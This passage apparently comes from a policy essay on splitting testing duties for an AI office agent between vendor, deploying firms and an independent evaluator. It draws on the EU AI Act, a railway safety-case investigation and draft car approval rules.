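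The argument for requiring deployers to do the testing is that only they can see the actual configuration. The vendor doesn't know that the building firm's accounting package has its own bank login, or that the bookkeeper uses the manager's password. Deployers also decide when to change these things. If the vendor alone were responsible, deployers would have less reason to be careful, and the vendor would have good reason to lock every setting.

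The law on AI models does not settle what testing a product like the office agent needs. According to Emmerson and colleagues, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not specify which technical tests give meaningful evidence. Systemic risks are harms that can spread widely through society. An unapproved payment at one building firm is very unlikely to count as one, and even if it did, a test of the model would not examine the firm's bank connections.

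The railway standard also describes the evidence that a safety case needs but, BSI notes, mostly does not specify who produces it, provided that the roles are independent. Each party may therefore assume that another has done the work. On the Cambrian project, the independent assessor gave its most serious rating to the lack of a full assessment of the French product. It dropped the objection after receiving a review by the French railway that predated changes to the design. Nobody had asked the assessor or Network Rail's expert groups to examine the product's detailed requirements critically.

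RAIB nevertheless concluded that Network Rail should have noticed the product safety case was missing, since a customer can ask for a document without understanding the software. So the most workable division is for the vendor to test the product, publish the conditions and supply a simple way to check them, while each company runs the checks and reports changes. The building firm's share might take an hour a month, mostly to compare the bank statement with the approvals.

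An independent evaluator still has to visit a random sample of companies, because both the vendor and its customers may prefer not to find a problem. Under the draft car rules, the approving authority chooses and tests the cars, and can recover the cost by charging the manufacturer fees. The office-agent vendor could likewise pay for the visits through a small charge on each subscription, with no say in which companies the evaluator picks.
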